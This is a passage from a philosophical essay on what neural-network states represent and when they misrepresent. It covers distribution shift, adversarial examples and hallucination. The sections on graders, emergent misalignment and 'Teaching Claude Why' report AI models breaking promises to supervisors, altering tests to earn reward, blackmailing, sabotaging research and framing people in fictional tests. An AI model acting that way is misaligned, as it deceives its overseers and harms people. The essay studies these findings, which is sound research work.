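Dretske had a way to separate properties that coincide by accident. If all the spheres in some region happened to be plastic, he argued, a state could depend on a thing's being a sphere without depending on its being plastic. This doesn't help much with CoinRun, because the game's code put the coin at the end of every training level, so the connection within those levels wasn't accidental.

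The critic is a more promising case of misrepresentation. Training adjusted the program's weights according to the difference between the critic's estimates and the rewards that followed. A selection theorist can therefore say that the critic's output stands for reward still to come, and that a high estimate beside the wall is false when the coin is elsewhere. The estimate is then an error by a standard that training set before the test. But that standard applies to the critic's output, and doesn't settle whether a state further inside the program stands for the wall or for the coin.

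### Pleasing the grader or the user

A later experiment tested for a similar ambiguity in language models. In reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores a model's answers. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader acts the same as one that follows the developers.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by fine-tuning copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. For the other, they reversed these preferences. None of the documents described how a model behaves. The researchers then compared how often each copy did what the grader was supposed to want:

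gap = (rate of a behaviour when the grader favours it and the other party opposes it) − (its rate when their preferences are reversed)

They needed both parties because changing only one party's preference had given unclear results. A model could infer that its users probably liked whatever the grader liked.

One test used early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish a coding task. The early version broke the promise 40 per cent of the time after training on documents that said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24 per cent of the time after training on documents that said the opposite. For the late version, the rates were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version also tended to follow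 the grader's preferences more than the early one did on questions of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning had made the model's behaviour depend more on what its grader seemed to want. It comes from one training run, and the fine-tuning could have had side effects, but these are unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two versions. But a broken promise doesn't show that the model misrepresented anything, since the model might have represented both parties' wishes exactly as the documents described them.

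The invented documents contained deliberately false claims about the grader, which raises a separate question about content. If the model's state for the grader kept its earlier content, the documents gave the model a false belief. If only the most recent training fixes content, it is less clear that the belief was false, since that training might have changed what the state stands for. The method relies on the model's representation of a grader being close enough to the one in the documents, and Højmark and colleagues admit that they don't know how close it has to be. Their experiment therefore assumes something about what the model's state represents in order to measure a disposition.

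Following the grader may earn more reward in training than following the developers. The grader's score is the reward, so following the grader does at least as well, and does better whenever the grader makes a mistake. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that had learned to get rewards by altering the tests used to check its code. On one question of coding style, its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. Training had rewarded the altered version for passing the tests even when it hadn't done the task, so someone who thinks that selection fixes content has a reason to conclude that it learned to follow the grader.

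### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning examples can also fit both a narrow habit and a broad one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code. The model then sometimes gave harmful answers to unrelated messages such as "I am bored". Later in 2025, Betley and colleagues reported other cases of narrow training with broad effects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment when the broad effects are harmful. Other training data can also cause it, such as examples of risky financial advice, which fit both "give bad financial advice" and "give bad advice".

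Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that a model learned the broad habit by default, but could learn the narrow one if they added a penalty to the loss to keep its other behaviour from changing. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a summary of the work, reports that a model with the narrow habit went back to the broad one when training continued without the penalty. The broad habit also gave a lower loss on the training examples, so the two habits aren't exactly tied, even though the examples seem to fit both descriptions equally well.

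Zhang and colleagues tried several schedules for the size of the training steps and found none that clearly reduced the broad effect at a similar or lower loss. The model's internal activity on the test questions, recorded before fine-tuning, predicted 20 to 50 per cent of the variation between questions in how harmful its answers were afterwards. What the model had learned earlier therefore seems to affect how far a new habit spreads.

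This would make sense on Dretske's 1988 account. If the model already had a state that stood for harmful advice in general, fine-tuning could have recruited it to control answers about finance, and its broad content would explain the broad effect. But fine-tuning might instead have strengthened several separate tendencies that led to similar answers. The studies show that the model gained a new disposition that depends partly on earlier training, but not what any of the states involved stands for.

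Some of the effect may also depend on incidental features of the examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately, but that much of this depended on differences in answer length. When the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make the models misaligned and realign them repeatedly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that measured misalignment can change substantially when different judges score the same answers. It describes the reason narrow training spreads so broadly as still contested.

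### Good behaviour with and without reasons

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied which kinds of training reduce such misbehaviour. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it did so 22 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar situations reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the examples also showed the assistant thinking carefully about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

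The assistant avoided the bad action in both sets of examples, which is consistent with either "don't harm people" or "don't take the bait in situations like these". Adding the reasons for avoiding it changes the target text, so a model that learns only to avoid the action predicts the examples less well. The reasons work somewhat like the randomly placed coins, because they make two functions differ on the training data.

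Training on close copies of the test situations also did little to improve the model's behaviour on separate checks. Training on conversations about a user's ethical dilemma worked better. A set of these with 3 million tokens, or pieces of text, reduced misbehaviour on the original tests as much as a set of test-like examples 28 times as large, and it gave better results on a wider audit. The quality of the advice also mattered, as the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit its written principles.

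Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem came from gaps in safety training. In unfamiliar situations, the model fell back on what its pretraining texts suggested an AI would do in a dramatic story. It also behaved worse when the AI in the test was not named Claude. The name may have been one of the properties that coincided with good behaviour in safety training. These results bear on which dispositions carry over, but they don't show that the model misrepresented anything when it behaved badly. It might have recognised blackmail as harmful and still chosen it, or it might never have represented the harm at all.

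### Whether built-in preferences can decide

If the data fit several functions equally well, something else must determine which one a network learns. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find yellow lines in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. The training data had not favoured colour over shape, so the preference came from the network's inductive bias, meaning its design or the way it learned.

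Many networks seem biased toward simple functions. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) discusses a proof that, in wide networks (those with many units in each layer), a surprisingly large share of the possible weight settings compute functions that much narrower networks could also compute. Trying random settings until one fitted the data would therefore probably produce a fairly simple function. It isn't yet clear how far this explains what ordinary training methods do.

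*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn 2026) describes related experiments from 2017, in which the same kind of network could memorise random labels perfectly, yet learn patterns from real labels that also held for new examples. A good fit to the training data therefore doesn't show which kind of function a network has learned. That depends on how the network's inductive biases combine with the data.

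Preferences of this kind can make two different networks produce similar outputs. The two small classifiers gave different results for foxes because one had a tail weight of −1. Weight decay, a common addition to training, shrinks every weight slightly at each step unless the examples counteract it. If the tail weight shrinks by 1 per cent a step, it is about −0.05 after 300 steps. With a muzzle weight of 1, the classifier then gives the fox a 0.86 probability of being a dog, almost the same as the classifier whose tail weight started at 0.

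Weight decay is a physical fact about how the network learned, and we can describe it without mentioning meaning, so it could meet Boghossian's demand for an account of meaning that doesn't presuppose meaning. But it explains only why both classifiers now treat foxes as dogs. If a network's content is whatever function its data and preferences produce, its content will always match its behaviour, so the network can never be wrong.

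A theorist could instead say that the content is the simplest function that fits the training data, even when the network doesn't quite compute it. If the adding network gave correct sums for nearly all large numbers but answered 5 for 90 + 60, that answer would be false, because addition is simpler than a function with a special exception. Kripke rejected a similar appeal to simplicity for speakers. He argued that simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses about what someone means, but can't create the fact that would make one of them true. It seems fair to reply that a network's bias toward simple functions is one of the causes of its weights, not just a guide for the people studying it.

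The harder problem is that the simplest property is often not the one people had in mind. For the maze agent, it may be "yellow" rather than "yellow line", and for the classifier, it is "long muzzle" rather than "dog". Teney and colleagues point out that a preference for shape would suit a bird recogniser, while a preference for colour could suit a system that reads traffic signs, so the same preference can lead to the intended property in one task and the wrong one in another. If simplicity fixes the classifier's content, its high output for a fox correctly represents a long muzzle and counts as an error only in the scoring.

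## Which failures under distribution shift are errors

The small classifier treats a fox as a dog because nothing in its training separated dogs from long muzzles. The fox was new to it, but not everything that goes wrong on new inputs is an error in the network's representations. A shift is a difference between whole collections of inputs or answers, whereas a misrepresentation happens on a single occasion, and either can occur without the other. A network from the park may correctly recognise a whippet in snow, though its training photographs showed neither whippets nor snow. The dog detector with the mislabelled wolves had a unit that fired at 70 long-haired cats in its own training photographs, before any shift.

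### New inputs and new answers

A distribution that pairs inputs with correct answers has two parts:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

P(x) is the probability of meeting the input x, and P(y | x) is the probability that y is the correct answer for x. Either can change while the other stays the same.

Suppose the dog network labels 98 per cent of sharp photographs correctly and 60 per cent of blurred ones. In the park, one photograph in ten is blurred, so the network's accuracy is 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 60, or about 94 per cent. On the farm, half the photographs are blurred, and accuracy falls to 79 per cent. Only P(x) has changed. The network responds to each picture as it did before, and each picture has the same correct label, so the lower accuracy isn't evidence of a new kind of mistake.

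When the animal shelter stops labelling dingoes "dog", P(y | x) changes. Accuracy falls even though the network, the photographs and the animals have not changed.

If the training distribution contains only dogs and cats, P(y | x) is undefined for a fox, because P(x, y) divided by P(x) is 0 divided by 0. Freiesleben (2023) similarly argues in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that training aims at the best possible predictor, which has definite values only for inputs with a positive probability. The training distribution therefore doesn't determine whether "dog" is the right label for the fox. Engineers who mark it wrong are relying on the distribution on the farm instead.

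We need a theory of content to decide whether a failure is also a misrepresentation, and four such theories give different answers. On Dretske's strict learning-period account (1981), a state means what it perfectly indicated in training. On the recruitment account, its meaning is fixed by what explains the role that training gave it. On the asymmetric dependence account, its meaning is fixed by which of its present causes depend on which others. On the forward-looking account, it means what further learning would make it better at indicating, so this account applies only to a network that is still learning, for instance by predicting its next camera image.

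### A blurred dog and a clear fox

Suppose rain on the farm camera blurs a dog, so that the dog unit stays silent and the cat unit fires. The silence isn't a misrepresentation unless silence itself stands for "no dog", because there is no tokening that could be false. All four accounts do count the cat unit's firing as false. Only cats set the unit off in training, and it came to control the label "cat" because it responded to them. Blurred dogs set it off now only because they look like cats. When the lens dries, a dog will appear where the network predicted a cat, and if the network is still learning, the unit will become less sensitive to blurred shapes.

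This agreement depends on how the training photographs looked. If most of the cat photographs had shown cats through a dirty window, soft outlines would have been correlated with cats in training, and it would be less clear that the unit meant "cat".

The accounts disagree about whether the dog unit makes an error when it fires at a fox in good light, because a sharper picture wouldn't stop it from firing. On the strict account, the firing is false, since only dogs set off the unit in training. The recruitment account doesn't settle the question, because responding to long muzzles lowered the loss as much as responding to dogs. On asymmetric dependence, the firing is false if foxes set off the unit only because dogs do, but true if both animals set it off only through their long muzzles, in which case the unit means "long muzzle". On the forward-looking account, it is false if further learning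 would make the unit distinguish foxes from dogs.

### When the world or the labels change

Suppose a town hall trains a door camera on photographs of its staff, labelled with their job titles. Every photograph labelled "mayor" shows Ruiz. She then loses an election to Okafor, and when she later visits, the camera outputs "mayor". The output is wrong, but the network's internal state that responded to her face may not be. Being Ruiz and being the mayor always coincided in training, so neither the strict account nor the recruitment account settles which of the two the state means. On asymmetric dependence, the state means "Ruiz" and is true, because her face triggers it whatever her job. It is probably true on the forward-looking account too, since further learning would more easily give her face a new label than make the state respond to Okafor.

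A person who had missed the election would have a false belief, because she has separate ideas of Ruiz and of the mayor and has wrongly connected them. The camera may have only one state for both. If it had been trained on dated photographs from several terms of office, it could have lowered the loss by representing the person and the office separately. Its connection between the two could then have become out of date, as a person's can.

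The dingo case is simpler. The shelter's old labels rewarded the unit for responding to dingoes, and dingoes set it off in training as directly as dogs did. On the first three accounts it therefore means "dog or dingo", and its firing at a dingo is still true after the shelter changes its files. The forward-looking account agrees if the network is learning to predict images, because the new filing system doesn't change the images it receives. The engineers score the response as an error, but on these accounts it isn't a misrepresentation.

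### Patterns that people can't see

An adversarial input is an input that somebody has altered slightly to mislead a model. The attacker usually keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the pixels in small steps that make the wrong label more probable. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020), Buckner describes a network that labelled a photograph of a panda correctly, but labelled it "gibbon" after researchers made changes that nobody could see. In another case, a face-recognition network identified a researcher wearing patterned glasses as a male colleague 88 per cent of the time.

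Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that failures on adversarial examples, which many researchers regarded as bugs, can also come from real patterns in the data. Suppose a network separates cats from dogs, and the label is 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. A pattern is useful if the average of the label times the pattern's strength is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero after an attacker makes the most damaging small change to each picture. Suppose the average is 0.8 for the shape of the head and 0.4 for a faint texture, and an attacker can lower the head-shape average by 0.1 and the texture average by 1. The averages after an attack are 0.7 and −0.6, so both patterns are useful but only head shape is robust. Ordinary training takes no account of attackers, so it rewards the network for using both.

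To test whether networks rely on such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They picked a new class for each training photograph, altered the photograph until an ordinary network put it in that class, and changed its label to match. To a person, the new labels look wrong, because a photograph that still looks like a dog may be labelled "cat". They trained a new network only on these photographs, then tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

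| How they picked the new class | CIFAR-10, accuracy on ordinary photographs | Restricted ImageNet, accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|
| No change (normal training) | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| At random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| The same substitute for every member of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would be about 10 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10. The results in the bottom row are more striking because the visible shapes there consistently pointed to a wrong answer, yet the network still learned something else useful. According to Buckner, Eric Wallace objected that the labels came from a correctly trained network, whose knowledge might have leaked into the new one. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this, but replied that only the faint patterns could have carried that knowledge.

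Suppose a state responds to a faint texture common in cats' fur, and an attacker adds this texture to a photograph of a dog. The state's meaning depends partly on how the network uses it. If later stages weigh it against the shape of the head and other clues, training has rewarded it for indicating the texture. The texture is in the photograph, so the state is true, and any misrepresentation comes later, when the network classifies the animal as a cat. If the state controls the label "cat" by itself, it is more like the bird's pecking state. Training rewarded it only when a cat was present, so it means "cat" and is false.

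People may differ less from networks here than the panda example suggests. Buckner reports a study by Zhou and Firestone in which people did well above chance at guessing which labels computers had given to adversarial pictures. Zhou and Firestone suggested that networks had never learned to distinguish looking like something from appearing to be that thing. A cloud, for example, can look like a dog without appearing to be one. A state that means "looks like a gibbon in some respect" could therefore be true of the altered panda.

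Buckner suggests that some of these patterns may be artefacts, regular patterns that arise when an instrument processes a signal, rather than noise or part of the world alone. For example, a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as it passes. This misleads anyone who thinks the horn itself has changed, but weather forecasters use the same effect to estimate speed. In Buckner's other example, from mathematics, we approximate a sudden jump by adding up smooth waves, and the total overshoots near the jump however many waves we add. The overshoot shows where the jump is, which might help someone timing a heartbeat, but it misleads us about the jump's height, which might endanger a patient whose doctor is setting the voltage of a pacemaker.

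Buckner concludes that whether a pattern is an artefact may depend on our purposes. If misrepresentation also depended on our purposes, the same state could be true for one user and false for another. The recruitment account can avoid this by tying a state's meaning to what training rewarded. A state that training recruited for timing heartbeats is right about the time of the jump, even if a doctor later misuses it to read the voltage.

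### Blind spots and interference

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* that not every adversarial input uses a pattern from the data. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got 62.0 per cent accuracy with random classes and 33.4 per cent with fixed substitutes. They then used a method of Preetum Nakkiran's to make alterations that fooled one network but not others trained the same way from different random starting weights. New networks trained on these photographs got only 11.3 and 7.8 per cent right, about the same as guessing.

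These alterations were also fragile. When the researchers flipped, cropped or slightly rotated the pictures and varied their colours, the network returned to the original label for 85.7 per cent of them, against 4.5 per cent for ordinary adversarial pictures. Crawford and colleagues call such inputs adversarial bugs and describe them as blind spots of one set of weights. In weak attacks, which could change each colour value by up to 3 steps on a scale of 255, about 40 per cent of the successful ones had hardly any effect on the other networks. With 8 steps, the figure was 0.2 per cent. Crawford and colleagues expect no sharp boundary between the two kinds.

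Another explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by letting their patterns of activity overlap, so that activating some features partly activates others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) presents strong evidence that attackers exploit this interference. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) finds that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that networks can be vulnerable without it.

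These findings fit those of Ilyas and colleagues better than the titles suggest. According to *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), training on adversarial inputs makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to overlap. In artificial data where the researchers had decided in advance which features were robust, the network dropped exactly the non-robust ones.

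Whether an attack produces an error therefore depends partly on why it succeeds. Suppose a cat state fires at a dog because of a blind spot, or because the attacker has activated a dozen unrelated features that overlap with it. No texture or shape typical of cats is present, and responding to that mixture never lowered the loss in training. On the recruitment account, the state is false. It is harder to call the state false on the asymmetric dependence account, since a blind spot might survive even if cats no longer activated the state. The blind spot would then resemble the electrode that makes the dog cells fire, and the state would fail Fodor's conditions for meaning "cat".

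### A date that nobody wrote

Language models sometimes make fluent but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, Steve says that such a model isn't wrong by its own standard, because it predicts the next piece of text well. He compares a language model's false sentence to one in Wikipedia, which misrepresents only through the people who read it. This view is plausible for a popular myth. If 80 in 100 writers would repeat the myth at a certain point, a model that gives it a probability of 0.8 has predicted them correctly.

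It is less plausible for the birthday. Kalai and colleagues proved that pretraining leads to false statements even when every training text is true. Nobody can work out a birthday from other facts, so the best a model can do if it was not trained on the date is to give each day a probability of about 1/365. If it has to write one, it will be wrong 364 times in 365. The share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample indicates how many the sample has missed. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear only once in the training text, we should expect the pretrained model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

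By assumption, no training text contains the wrong date, so a sentence stating it has zero probability in the training distribution. A model that writes that sentence has departed from the distribution it learned to imitate, and is wrong even as a predictor of text. But this doesn't show that any state inside the model misrepresented the birthday. If the model gives every day the same probability, that may accurately reflect its lack of evidence, and the false sentence appears only when a program picks one of the days and prints it. A model that gave a single wrong date a probability of 0.9 would be a better candidate for misrepresentation, because some state in it would favour that date.

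Some theorists define facts by the training distribution. *Innovation* (2026) uses a framework in which a fact is any statement in the support of the distribution of documents. A model that learned from Wikipedia hallucinates if it can produce statements that Wikipedia doesn't contain. A true discovery would therefore count as a hallucination, while a mistake copied from Wikipedia would not. This definition is convenient for proving theorems, but as a theory of truth it would make every sentence in the training data correct. The crude causal theory has the same problem.

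### Training for accuracy

Later training on people's ratings may give a model a new standard. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues, as Coelho Mollo and Millière do, that such training can make tracking the truth one of the model's tasks. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) argues instead that pretrained states represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards what people believe, which may be false.

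Which of these is right seems to depend on who or what assigns the score. Raters who share a misconception will reward it, as in the earlier example of the 40 false answers. When a program assigns the score by running the model's code or checking its proof, the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Training can then select states for being right about the code or the proof, at least where the check covers everything that matters.

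Scoring with a perfect answer key can still encourage false statements. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30 per cent chance of being right can expect 0.3 points from a guess and none from saying "I don't know". If a wrong answer scored −1, the guess would be worth 0.3 − 0.7, or −0.4, and the model would do better to abstain. Training with the usual scoring rewards guessing, but it does so because some guesses are right, so a wrong guess still fails by the standard that training set. On the recruitment account, the answer can therefore be false even though the habit of guessing is a success.

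A simpler argument that the answer is false appeals to the designers' intentions. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that designers build a language model to answer questions with true sentences, and that their intentions give it this function. A false answer is then a malfunction, whatever the details of training. The standard comes from people, as it does when a doorbell malfunctions. This account may be all that users need for the sentences they read, but it doesn't tell us what a state in the middle of the network stands for.

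A model doesn't have to understand any of these standards for them to apply to it. Coelho Mollo and Millière avoid claiming that models have any conception of truth, but a state can be false in a system that has none, as the young bird's is when it avoids a viceroy.

Each verdict in the table is about an internal state, even where the network's output is clearly wrong. The last two rows concern a state that strongly favours one wrong date. If Fodor is right that causes not met in training also count, each "false" in the second column becomes "true".

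| Case | Strict learning period | Recruitment | Asymmetric dependence | Forward-looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred dog sets off the cat unit | False | False | False | False |
| Fox sets off the dog unit | False | Open: dogs and long muzzles were equally useful | False, unless both animals act only through the muzzle | False if learning would separate them |
| Former mayor's face sets off the "mayor" state | Open: person and office coincided | Open, for the same reason | True: it means "Ruiz" | Probably true |
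| Dingo sets off the dog unit after the labels change | True | True | True | True |
| Attacker adds a faint texture of cats to a dog | True: only the texture was always present | True if the state is one clue among several; false if it decides the label | True if cats act on it only through the texture | False if later images would expose the disguise |
| Attacker exploits a blind spot in the cat state | False | False | Perhaps no content, as with the electrode | False if later images would expose the mistake |
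| Wrong birthday, after text prediction only | Not false about the birthday: the state tracked text | Not false about the birthday, for the same reason | Open: every link to the person runs through text | Open: later text may never give the date |
| Wrong birthday, after training for accuracy | No clear content: the model made mistakes throughout | False | Open, as before | False if the feedback continues |

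### Wrong labels in the training data

In most of these cases the training examples were correct, but real annotators make mistakes. Whether those mistakes affect content depends on whether they follow a pattern. Suppose annotators press the wrong key for 2 in every 100 huskies and label them "wolf". If nothing in the pictures distinguishes those huskies, the lowest average loss on new pictures comes from giving every husky a 0.98 probability of being a dog. No state could lower the loss further by responding to the slips, so they don't become part of what any state means. If the annotators instead write "wolf" whenever there is snow, a state that responds to huskies in snow will lower the loss, and training may recruit it to produce the label "wolf". On the recruitment account, that state would correctly represent huskies in snow, and only the label would be wrong.

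A large network may also memorise the labelling errors one by one, since networks can learn random labels perfectly, as Freeborn describes. It might have a state that activates only for one photograph of a husky mislabelled as a wolf, and that pushes the output towards "wolf". If selection gives that state any content, it is something like "that photograph", and it is hard to see how the state could ever misrepresent.

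On Dretske's 1981 account, wrong labels matter less than wrong firings. A mislabeled husky is still a dog, so the dog unit can fire at it and still indicate dogs perfectly, which the account requires. But if the unit fires at a wolf even once during training, it no longer indicates dogs perfectly.

The altered photographs used by Ilyas and colleagues are an extreme case. A person would call every label wrong, yet a network trained on these photographs and labels could label many ordinary photographs correctly. Calling an example mislabelled assumes that some patterns in it matter more than others, and labellers usually decide which patterns matter by looking.

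### A state that is wrong from the start

All these mistakes are exceptions to a pattern of success. Mendelovici (2012) asks in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation* whether a state could be false from the beginning, and in the same way each time. Suppose nothing has the colours we see, and red things merely share a way of reflecting light. Every experience of red would be false but still useful. You could find your red car in a car park by its colour, because it would cause the same false experience every day.

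Dretske's theory can't easily allow this. As Mendelovici notes, the 1988 version lets a state represent a property only if instances of that property caused it on rewarded occasions, and in this example there are no instances of red. The way the objects reflect light caused the experience on those occasions, so the experience would represent that and be true. A theory that relies on history can allow lasting error after a shift, if a property was present during learning and has since disappeared, but it can't allow error that starts with the learning.

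Fodor's theory has trouble here too, because it implies that if red things didn't cause the experience, things that reflect light in that way wouldn't either. But if nothing is red, then red things don't cause the experience, and things that reflect light in that way still do. Fodor could appeal to a law with no actual instances that connects red with the experience, but Mendelovici finds it implausible that such a law would be more basic than the connection that actually produces the experience.

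Mendelovici thinks that a theory of content shouldn't settle whether things like colours exist. If it did, we could conclude that colours exist merely because we have experiences of them and find those experiences useful, without examining the surfaces of things. A defender can reply that experiences of red represent a way of reflecting light, and that we were wrong about what they represent. Mendelovici answers that introspection, behaviour and the workings of the brain are also evidence of what a state represents.

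One of Mendelovici's examples involves a shift from Earth to the moon. A dictionary feels heavy, and you can use the feeling to pick it out in a dark room. You might also infer that it would be hard to lift on the moon, which is false. A possible explanation is that the feeling represents heaviness as belonging to the dictionary alone, when heaviness also depends on the planet. The feeling would then be false on Earth too, but reliable enough there for the mistake not to matter.

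A robot could fail in much the same way. Suppose it learned on Earth to predict from an object's appearance how much force it would need to lift the object. On the moon, its predictions are about six times too high. Mass and the force needed were proportional throughout training, so the recruitment account leaves open which of them the robot's internal state represents. If the state represents mass, it is still true on the moon, and the error occurs at a later stage, which converts mass into force at the Earth's rate. If the state represents the force needed, it was true in training but is false on the moon.

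On Mendelovici's kind of explanation, the state might have been false all along, because it represented a heaviness that nothing has. The robot's behaviour gives us no reason to prefer this reading, since the robot would fail in the same way on the moon on all three readings, and it has no introspective reports. It seems better to say that the state represented something it actually tracked. The objection is harder to dismiss for colour, because what it is like to see red seems to be evidence of what the experience represents.
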